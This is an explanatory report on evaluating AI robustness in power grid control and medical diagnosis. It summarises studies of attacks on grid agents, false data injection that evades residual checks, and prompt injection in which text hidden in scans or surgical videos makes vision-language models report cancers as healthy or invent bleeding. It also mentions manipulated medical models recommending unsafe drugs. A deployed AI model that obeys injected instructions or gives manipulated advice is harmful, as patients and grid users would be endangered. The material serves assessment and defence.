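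## Assessing AI for power grid control

Power companies use, or plan to use, learned models for forecasting, predictive maintenance, cyberattack detection, automatic control, customer chatbots and advice to operators (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*). The harm from an attack depends on the model's job. A falsified forecast could leave the grid with too little reserve, and a manipulated controller could destabilise it.

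According to the same report, market operators already use price forecasts routinely, while language models are advisers for now. Learned controllers are further from deployment. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), who developed the *MARL2GRID-TR* benchmark with grid operators, state that agents trained on it are not ready for real grids. They suggest testing such agents offline first, then in shadow mode, where a model runs alongside the operators but nobody carries out its recommendations. The control experiments described below all used simulated grids, so they can show how a model fails but not how often it would fail in a control room.

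### What the simulated grids test

Much of the research on AI for grid control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. At each five-minute step, an agent receives data on generation, demand and line flows, and can connect or disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. The simulator then calculates the new flows. The contest series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) uses Grid2Op to compare agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. RL2Grid is a standard benchmark for a single agent that controls the whole grid. MARL2Grid-TR divides the grid among several agents, because real grids have several control zones.

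Engineers name test grids by their number of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. MARL2Grid-TR has grids of 14, 36 and 118 buses, and an episode lasts a week or four weeks of simulated time. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps disconnects. The episode ends early if part of the grid is cut off or demand goes unmet, and survival is the share of the episode completed by then. These are average survival rates over two years of test data:

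| Agent | 14 buses, changing connections | 118 buses, adjusting generators and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 18% | 29% |
| Follows a simple rule for reconnecting lines | not reported | 34% |
| One learned agent for the whole grid (PPO) | 38% | 67% |
| Several learned agents (MAPPO) | 79% | 58% |

Changing connections is the harder task because the number of options grows exponentially with the number of connected items. A substation with seven connected items has 63 possible rearrangements, and one with 17 has 65,535. The learned agents failed at this task on the 118-bus grid. Training agents to respect explicit safety limits did not solve the problem, as those agents survived for at most 19% of an episode on the 14-bus grid.

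MARL2Grid-TR tests agents on planned maintenance and sudden line outages but always gives them true readings, so a good score is not evidence that an agent can cope with falsified ones. The simulator also leaves out events that last less than a few seconds, the detailed behaviour of protective equipment and some limits on what operators can do. The benchmark does not explicitly test the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component.

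An assessor still needs these survival figures as a baseline. An agent that never acts ignores its readings, so it would keep 100% of its usual reward when an attacker falsifies them, yet the 14-bus grid would still fail after 18% of an average episode. Robustness given as a percentage of normal performance means little unless the report also states the normal performance.

### Attacks on grid agents

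The first well-known attacks on L2RPN winners changed the grid itself by disconnecting power lines. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker that was limited to about a sixth of the lines and one attack every 50 steps. One winning agent normally kept the grid running for all 864 steps, or three days. It lasted 104 steps when lines were disconnected at random and seven steps against the trained attacker. Attackers trained on one agent also worked against others, so keeping an agent's code secret would not have protected it.

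Adversarial training only partly helped another winning agent. Under attack, its average survival rose from 46 steps to 333, still well short of 864. In the ten scenarios without an attack, it had averaged 738 steps before the training and no longer caused blackouts afterward. The readings were accurate throughout, so these results show how an agent responds to the loss of equipment but not to false data.

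Tjhay and colleagues tested false data on the 14-bus grid, averaging over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). As described earlier, the assistant mostly kept more than 90% of its usual reward under random sensor faults and under a gradient-based attacker, but less than 30% under an attacker that had learned when to strike. Survival time followed the same pattern. The researchers also counted how often false readings changed the recommended action, and scored how closely the new action resembled the original, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

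| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, a new one in 20% of steps | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, a new one in 80% of steps | 26.6 | 0.004 |
| Gradient-based attacker, readings changed by up to 10% | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 |

At 288 steps a day, the learned attacker changed about 15 recommendations daily and the gradient-based attacker one every two days. The number of changed actions alone does not measure harm. Frequent random faults changed 16 times as many actions as the gradient-based attacker, but the assistant still kept over 90% of its reward. It did so by taking more actions, which lowered the reward per action. An assessor should therefore report the number of actions as well as the total reward.

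The experiment does not separate the effect of the learned attacker's timing from that of its looser limits, which let it blank or greatly inflate up to three readings at once. Running the attacker under the 10% limit alone would show how much of the damage came from timing. The paper also reports no test of whether a control room's error checks would have caught the blanked or enormous readings. If the checks would have caught them, the figure of below 30% overstates the danger.

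Tjhay and colleagues also measured recovery, but some of the results are misleading. Under the learned attacker, drops in reward were rarer, shorter and shallower on average than under the gradient-based one, although the grid failed far sooner. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst drop has no recovery to measure. Evaluations should report recovery times alongside the share of episodes that ended in failure.

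More usefully, the test also identified the assistant's weak points. The assistant was most likely to change its recommendation when the attacker falsified certain line flows or the load at one substation. An operator could protect those meters first or install a second meter beside them.

### A safety check between the model and the grid

Operators can also stop a bad recommendation after the model makes it. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) simulated local grids after a fault and had language models choose which switches to operate to restore power. Before a switch could connect a blacked-out area to a live line, a separate program calculated the result. It blocked any action that would re-energise the fault, overload equipment by more than 0.5% or push voltages outside the range of 90% to 110% of normal.

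The five models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than today's best. In the main test they made 16 to 21 unsafe proposals per 100 episodes. Across all the tests the program blocked 15,706 actions, and replaying them showed that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. No unsafe action took effect, because the program blocked the ones the models proposed.

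The models performed well on average but badly in their worst episodes. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 for the best restoration plan they could find and 1 for doing nothing. Every model matched the best plan in at least half of its episodes, and average regret was between 0.08 and 0.15. But in the worst 5% of episodes, regret was at least 0.81 for every model, which is close to leaving customers without power. Two conventional methods also did better than the best language model when reports from the grid were noisy.

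Poor information did more harm than changes to the grid. One model's average regret rose from 0.065 with complete, accurate reports to 0.158 when reports were sparse and often wrong. Altering the grid's layout, adding local generation or loading the equipment more heavily changed regret by at most 0.023, and none of these differences was statistically clear. With 200 cases for each change, the tests could have missed a modest effect.

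The safety program calculated the result of each action from the true state of the simulated grid. In a real control room, it would have only measurements to work from, and an attacker who falsified them could cause errors in both the model and the safety program.

### False data injection and the residual check

False data injection means sending a control room false measurements so that its estimate of the grid's state is wrong. The main defence is older than machine learning and relies on having more measurements than unknowns. If 100 MW flows into a substation and the meters on its two outgoing lines read 60 and 40 MW, the readings agree. If the first of those meters reads 50 MW instead, 10 MW is missing and at least one reading must be wrong.

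A computer does this for the whole grid at once. It finds the voltages and angles that best fit all the measurements, then calculates what each meter should have read. The difference between the actual and calculated reading is the residual, rᵢ. If σᵢ is the usual error of meter i, the check adds up

J = Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

and raises an alarm when J passes a threshold. With m measurements and n unknowns, J averages m − n when there is only ordinary meter noise. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated a 14-bus grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, so J should average 45. A threshold of about 70 gives a false alarm in 1% of checks. An error ten times the usual size in one typical reading would add about 62 to J and set off the alarm.

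A grid is harder to attack than an image classifier because changes that would fool the model usually contradict the laws of electricity. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a comparison in which a one-step gradient attack quickly fooled an image classifier while barely changing the picture. The same kind of attack rarely succeeded against a detector of false grid data, and J passed its threshold before the success rate became high.

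The result also casts doubt on Tjhay and colleagues' assumption that the check misses changes of up to 10%. If a meter is normally accurate to 1%, a lone change of 10% is ten times the usual error and would probably be caught. With less accurate meters it might pass. An assessor can avoid this guesswork by running the operator's own residual check on every attacked input. The attack success rate should count only inputs that both mislead the model and pass the check.

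However, the check can miss false readings that are consistent with one another. In the substation example, readings of 90, 50 and 40 MW also add up, so they pass the check even if they are false. Hoque and colleagues measured the effect in a full simulation. Consistent false readings shifted an estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees, but J averaged 43.6 with and without them, and the check raised no alarms. The same thing happened on a 118-bus grid. Xiao and Weng (2026) conclude in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that this limit comes from the measurements themselves and does not depend on how well the attacker knows the grid.

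More elaborate attacks can evade both the residual check and a learned detector, but Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks that escape detection more often tend to retain less of their intended effect on the grid. An assessor should therefore measure both the escape rate and the effect on the grid. Zografopoulos and colleagues also recommend moving target defence, in which the operator changes line settings or swaps detection models from time to time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. This makes an attack harder but does not remove the blind spot.

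### How well and how quickly detectors work

Learned detectors are meant to catch what the residual check misses, but their published scores can be too high. Hoque and colleagues trained one on 1,529 half-second windows of electrical measurements and network traffic, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. Its F1 score, averaged over the six classes, depended on how they divided the data:

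| Training and test data | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Trained on earlier data, tested on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Shuffling leaks information, because a test window may come half a second after a nearly identical training window. Keeping blocks together removes most of this leakage and lowers the score by only 0.03. The larger drops come from testing on later data. Drift explains them better than smaller training sets do, because scores tended to fall further for later test blocks, where the training set was larger. Four other types of model also lost between 0.05 and 0.12 when tested on later data instead of shuffled data.

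Even 0.80 may be too high, because each kind of attack in the public dataset the researchers used comes from a separate recording session, and the detector may have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack. To rule that out, someone would have to record several kinds of attack and normal operation in one session.

The attacks a detector can catch also depend on the data it receives. On real control traffic, a detector given only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% of those that changed a reported value, because the value is not in the header. Its false-alarm rate was 2.4%, which amounts to about six false alarms per eight-hour shift if it checks every two minutes. In a separate simulation, a detector that combined traffic and residuals caught 6% of the physically consistent injections, about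 the same as its false-alarm rate.

Papers seldom report detection times. Hoque and colleagues come closest to doing so, with two monitors that track the grid's estimated state from step to step. One compares each estimate with a forecast and adds up the errors using CUSUM. The other learns which combinations of voltages and angles are normal and measures how far the current estimate is from them.

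The forecast monitor detected a large, sudden false shift almost immediately. When the false shift grew by only 0.02 degrees per step, the monitor detected 10% of cases on the 14-bus grid and 14% on the 118-bus grid, because the forecast adapted to the change. The pattern monitor detected all 50 cases on the smaller grid but only 48% on the larger one. Testing on a small grid can therefore make a monitor seem more reliable than it is.

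These figures are the shares detected before a short recording ended, after 40 steps on the larger grid. They do not measure how long detection took, but another result allows a rough estimate. On the 14-bus grid, the pattern monitor's reading stood out clearly from normal variation once the false shift reached 0.36 degrees. At 0.02 degrees per step, that takes 18 steps, or an hour and a half if a step lasts five minutes. At 0.10 degrees per step, it takes four steps, or 20 minutes.

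On the 118-bus grid, the researchers ran 90 recordings without an attack, a total of 3,600 steps. The forecast monitor raised a false alarm in six of them, or about once every 600 steps. On a five-minute cycle, that is about once every two days. The pattern monitor raised only one false alarm, too few to estimate a rate. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors tested only in idealised simulations often fail under real noise, communication delays and the effects of protective equipment, so an operator should measure both figures again on its own data.

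### Proving limits for a power-flow network

A learned model can also replace a slow calculation. Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking any limit on generators, voltages or lines. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the solution from the loads. One design, the voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates everything else from those voltages. It was 6,780 times as fast as a conventional solver on a 57-bus grid and about 60,000 times as fast on a 793-bus grid.

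Speed is of little use if the settings overload a generator, so Giraud and colleagues looked for each network's worst violation in two ways. They ran the network on 5,000 test cases, and they used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the violation over every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The verifier can only prove that a violation never exceeds a given value, so they ran it with different values to narrow down the bound.

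They also trained a second version of each network with an added penalty on the violation that a fast bound-propagation method could not rule out. The table gives the worst violation of generator output limits for the voltage networks, in per unit. This is a multiple of a reference value, normally 100 MW for power on these test grids.

| Grid | Worst in tests, ordinary training | Worst in tests, with the penalty | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, with the penalty |
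|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

For the ordinary 57-bus network, the tests found no violation above 0.10 per unit (10 MW). If future loads resemble the test cases, fewer than about one in 1,600 should cause a larger violation, with 95% confidence. But the tests could have missed a rare combination of loads that causes a much larger one. The proof rules out only violations above 68.89 per unit (6,889 MW), which is more than five times the grid's total load and too loose a limit for any operator to use.

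Much of the gap comes from loose bounds, which become looser as the verifier combines voltages and currents to calculate power. The researchers also stopped each search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, so more computing time might tighten the results. When they narrowed the range of loads almost to a single point, the bounds for the voltage networks were still substantial, which they attribute to the nonlinear calculations and the limits of the verifier.

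The penalty cut the proved bound on 57 buses to 0.73 per unit, but the worst error found in testing rose from 0.10 to 0.30. The true worst case is between 0.10 and 68.89 for the ordinary network and between 0.30 and 0.73 for the penalised network. Because these ranges overlap, the penalty could have lowered or raised the true worst case. The penalised network is still the better candidate for service, because an operator can plan for an error of up to 73 MW but not one of up to 6,889 MW.

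On the 57-bus grid, the proof for the penalised network rules out any line overload across the whole range of loads. A generator setting that is slightly too high is easy to correct, since a simple program can cap it at the limit. Voltages and line flows cannot be capped this way because they depend on all the settings together.

That makes the voltage result on 793 buses more worrying. The penalty reduced the proved bound from 53 per unit to 0.35, where 1 per unit is the normal voltage. If the permitted range is 0.90 to 1.10, as in Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's simulation, a violation of 0.35 could mean a voltage of 1.45 or 0.55 per unit. A 400 kV line could then be at 580 kV or 220 kV, either of which would be an emergency. The worst violation in the tests was 0.05, so the network may never come near those values, but the proof does not exclude them. Giraud and colleagues accept that the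 bound may have to fall further before widespread use.

The proofs also depend on conditions outside the verifier's calculation:

- The voltages that the network predicts do not match the requested loads exactly. On the 793-bus grid the average mismatch at a single load was about 15% for active power, the part that does useful work. The proof is about the state that the network describes, which is not quite the state the real grid would be in.
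- The calculation assumes a fixed set of lines. If a storm or an attacker disconnects one, the proof no longer applies.
- Loads above 100% or below 60% of nominal are outside the range, so an unusually hot afternoon could end the guarantee.
- Falsified loads within the range are covered, but only in a limited sense. If an attacker makes a load of 100 MW look like 80 MW, the network's answer satisfies the proved limits for 80 MW, and the grid is still short of 20 MW.

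The other design in the paper, the power network, predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional solver. It meets the loads exactly and is still 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the whole problem. The verifier can bound its generator settings but not the line flows, which come from the solver's repeated approximations. In tests on the 300-bus grid, this design produced larger line overloads than the voltage network, with no proven limit on their size. An operator therefore has to choose between a design that meets the loads exactly and one whose line flows a verifier can bound.

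### Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029-2

Operators in the European Union may have a legal duty to produce such evidence. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their working lives. Tjhay and colleagues quote the article as calling for measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. An operator would need legal advice on whether an assistant that only recommends actions counts as a safety component.

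The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would begin to apply to the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An operator should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

Article 15 gives no method for measuring robustness, and technical standards are meant to fill that gap. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess neural networks. Two of its properties fit a grid assistant well. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same, and performance holds up, when the input varies within a stated range. Reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a forbidden state, such as a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the standard mainly suits classification and regression and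 supplies no performance metrics for its properties.

They propose their own metrics instead, measuring stability by changed actions and reachability by the number of steps before grid failure. These metrics are sensible, but 35 simulated episodes can only reveal failures, not rule them out. The proof by Giraud and colleagues that no line overloads on the 57-bus grid is closer to what a formal method should deliver, though it covers one calculation rather than an agent that acts for weeks. Neither kind of evidence addresses manipulated training data or stolen information, which Article 15 also covers.

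There is also no agreed pass mark. Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work to set thresholds with grid operators. Until then, an operator has to decide, and justify in writing, how much lost survival time or how large a proved violation it will accept.

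## Assessing AI for medical diagnosis

Unlike power grid readings, which have to agree with one another, an X-ray has no internal check for tampering. If someone alters its pixels between the scanner and the model, the file can still look like an ordinary X-ray. A hospital therefore has to consider who could access an image and what they would gain by changing it. It also has to prepare for unintended changes, for which the evidence from real hospitals is much better.

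### Who could alter an image, and why

Many images come from outside the hospital that uses them. As Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, an outside radiology practice may send them on an unprotected CD or through a server, and the hospital may then pass them to another company that runs the model. Each step gives different people access:

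| Where | Who could interfere | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging practice, or the disc it sends | Staff, or anyone who handles the disc | Payment for a treatment |
| Hospital archive or network | An insider or intruder | Blackmail, sabotage |
| Connection to an outside model | Someone who intercepts the data or controls a browser extension | Blackmail, sabotage |
| The model itself | A supplier, or someone who can retrain it | Sales of a drug or device |

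The last row covers attacks on the model instead of the image. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might manipulate a medical language model to their advantage. In its experiments, the manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

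Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that billing gives people a reason to attack medical models. For example, an insurer might pay for an eye operation only if a model finds enough damage in a photograph of the retina. The clinic that takes the photograph earns money from the operation, so it has an incentive to alter the file to make the model find more damage, and it can do this without breaking into a computer system. An insurer that handles the photograph has the opposite incentive.

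*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises technical reasons for concern about attacks on medical AI. Experts often disagree about borderline images, so a wrong answer may not stand out. Medical images are highly standardised, so an alteration doesn't have to work in different light or from different angles, as a sticker on a stop sign does. Many medical models also share the same basic design, so an attack on one is easier to reuse on another.

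This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but the ophthalmology example is hypothetical. The attack studies below are experiments, so they don't measure how often anyone attacks a model in clinical use. A dishonest clinic has simpler options, such as submitting another patient's photograph or a false billing code. But a successful attack would look like an ordinary model error, so a lack of reports would be only weak evidence that attacks don't happen.

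Some precautions are cheap enough to take anyway. If the scanner attaches a digital signature to each file, the hospital can detect any later change, though not one made before signing. An insurer could have a doctor re-read a random sample of the images that led to payments.

### Chest X-rays redrawn by an image generator

Most attacks described so far change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, instead had an image generator redraw the whole X-ray so that it looked similar but misled the classifier. The attacker had full access to the classifier. One task was to detect atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and the other was to label many diseases at once. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing:

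| Task and classifier | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

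The redrawn images lowered the AUROC most in every row, but the comparison is probably unfair to the older attacks. Projected gradient descent barely affected two of the atelectasis classifiers, which is surprising for an attack with full access and no defence to overcome. In three of the six rows, it lowered the AUROC less than a one-step attack did. That is a warning sign if both attacks had the same budget, but they may not have, since the one-step images were much noisier. Their structural similarity to the originals was 0.52, compared with 0.81 for projected gradient descent.

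Redrawing also failed on some images. An attack that pushed every atelectasis image to the wrong side of the threshold would give an AUROC of zero. If the reported figures cover all the test images, many of those images must have kept their correct label.

A clinician compared the redrawn images with the originals. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but for only 73.8% of those in the multi-disease task. For the other 26.2%, the image generator had changed the diagnosis, so a changed answer from the model might have been correct. The atelectasis results are therefore better evidence of a fault in the classifiers. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that using several radiologists would make the results more convincing.

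Simple defences hardly helped. For EfficientNet with many diseases, blurring the redrawn images raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Training on altered images helped most, raising it to 0.536, but this was still far below the 0.799 on unaltered images.

### Instructions hidden in images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in writing. Because it can read words inside an image, an attacker can place an instruction there, which is a form of prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues tested this with images from 18 cancer patients, including CT scans, photographs of skin and tissue slides. They put an instruction in either the image or the accompanying text, telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The attacker needed no access to the model itself.

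| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack | Reported success rate | Success rate among cancers first detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The reported rate is the increase in the share of cancers missed. The last column divides that increase by the share of cancers the model detected without an attack, assuming that no attack made a model notice a cancer it had otherwise missed. By that measure, GPT-4o and Reka Core were equally vulnerable. Reka Core's reported rate is lower only because it missed more cancers without an attack.

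The study's 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, so they are not independent trials. Because every image showed cancer, the experiment also could not test whether an instruction would make a model report disease in a healthy patient.

For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text worked about as well as easily legible text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tested three defences: an instruction to behave ethically, a second copy of the model to check the answer, and both together. None of these worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

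Somewhat newer models did better but still failed often. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short surgical videos. The tasks included detecting bleeding and spotting a sponge left inside the patient. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | No attack | False statement in the text | False statement shown throughout the video |
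|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini (high setting) | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than twice as accurate as its predecessor when the false statement stayed on screen, and its output sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video. When the statement appeared only briefly, at the beginning or end, its accuracy was 71% to 73%. These four models date from 2024 and 2025, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on the version it plans to use.

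The attacks could also cause false alarms. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when the screen showed a false message that there was bleeding. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. In clips with bleeding and a false message that there was none, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%.

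A certificate would cover few of these changes. Suppose hidden text occupies 2% of a 224 × 224 X-ray, or about 1,000 pixels. If each of those pixels changes by half the brightness range, the L2 norm of the change is about 16, while the smoothing results for photographs have radii of 0.5 to 3. Fainter text that changes each pixel by five grey levels has a norm of about 0.6, which the larger radii could cover. If redrawing an X-ray changes its pixels by five grey levels on average, the norm is at least 4.4, which exceeds all of them. A hospital can compare these norms with the radius a supplier gives for a diagnostic model. The smoothing certificates also apply only to classifiers with a fixed list of labels, not to models that write reports.

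### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed medical model involved no attacker. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software, developed the model to warn of sepsis before doctors recognise it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

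In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

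To explain the difference in results, Singh pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and the time of a doctor's intervention to mark its onset. The Michigan team also used clinical criteria, and it excluded predictions made after a doctor had acted. These differences change the correct answer for some patients with the same inputs. So although the model had moved to a new hospital and the data were several years newer, the change between the two evaluations does not qualify as covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same.

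A later study shows how much the timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports results for 77,000 patients at the same hospital:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The fall of 25 to 34 points cannot be explained by a move to a new hospital, because the model and the hospital stayed the same. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model's predictions relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics. The gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result was smaller, at 13 to 20 points, so timing alone could have caused it.

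Covariate shift may still have contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, a range that may partly reflect differences between patients. Separating the causes would require applying the same definition and cut-off time at both the original hospitals and the new one, which neither Michigan study did. The number of alerts did jump at many hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, but the pandemic cannot explain the 2021 result because the data end in October 2019.

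Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and each hospital can tune it on its own patients. It also uses clinical criteria, called Sepsis-3, to define the condition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems:

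| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis began | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

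The first version's AUROC in the same study was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site and, unlike the old one, still worked reasonably well before doctors suspected sepsis. But its alerts were live, while the old version ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and that could make the new version look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

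Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

The thresholds also differ too much for one hospital to copy another's. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer there. The model did worse at the two referral hospitals, whose patients were more complex and often developed sepsis later. Patient mix could explain this, but each site had tuned its own model, so the study cannot isolate that cause. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) also finds that the second version's performance still differs substantially depending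 on how sepsis is defined.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. A hospital still using it can tell that something is wrong without a drift monitor, but it needs a test that counts only predictions made early enough to help.

### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the inputs of chest X-ray models in two ways that radiologists could easily see. A new pattern of lung damage became common in March 2020, and patients with other illnesses stayed away from hospital. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used these changes to test drift monitors on 239,235 X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada.

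The AUROC of a model that looked for 14 findings barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but a monitor that combined image features with the model's outputs raised an alarm, after a delay, both when the wave began and when it ended. The monitor compared samples of 500 X-rays from separate 30-day periods, and collecting enough images took longer when lockdown reduced the number of patients. The researchers did not correct for repeated tests, so a monitor run this way would also raise some alarms by chance.

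They then changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 X-rays in each sample. The combined monitor was usually the most sensitive, and one that used only the model's outputs was nearly as good. Sensitivity depended heavily on which patients became more common:

| Group added to the new sample | Share of new sample replaced before an alarm | Approximate change in the group's share |
|---|---|---|
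| Aged 18–35 | 5% | 6% to 11% |
| Aged 65 or over | 30% | 62% to 73% |
| Men | 40% | 50% to 70%, if they began at half |

With only 500 X-rays in each sample, the monitor never detected the change in the share of men. Collecting 4,000 X-rays takes 20 days at a clinic that does 200 scans a day, but almost three years at a clinic that does four a day. The smaller clinic would do better to count male and female patients directly, since its records already include age and sex.

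The AUROC may have stayed stable because it was an average over 14 findings, so a drop in performance on one might barely change it. Scores for individual findings were more sensitive in the artificial tests, but also noisier. The model may also have handled many of the new images correctly, in which case the change in inputs did little harm.

Measured accuracy can also stay the same while real accuracy falls. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a drift alarm should prompt the hospital to choose a new sample. Software extracted their labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists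 write could affect those labels.

An alarm about the images also gives little indication of how much harm a change has done. In experiments by Badea and colleagues, the average shift in a model's predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much those probabilities had worsened. Signals from the image features predicted this no better than assuming the average loss from other kinds of change. Both X-ray models had missed the quality standard that the researchers set in advance, so the result needs repeating on a stronger model. For now, it supports estimating the effect of a change from the model's outputs rather than from image features, and confirming the estimate with fresh labels.

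### Monitoring with late labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have a known error rate. One such test checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. Suppose a hospital requires its sepsis model to catch at least 60% of cases. The hospital would need data from about 150 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four-site study, that means it would need reliable labels for about 4,600 patient encounters.

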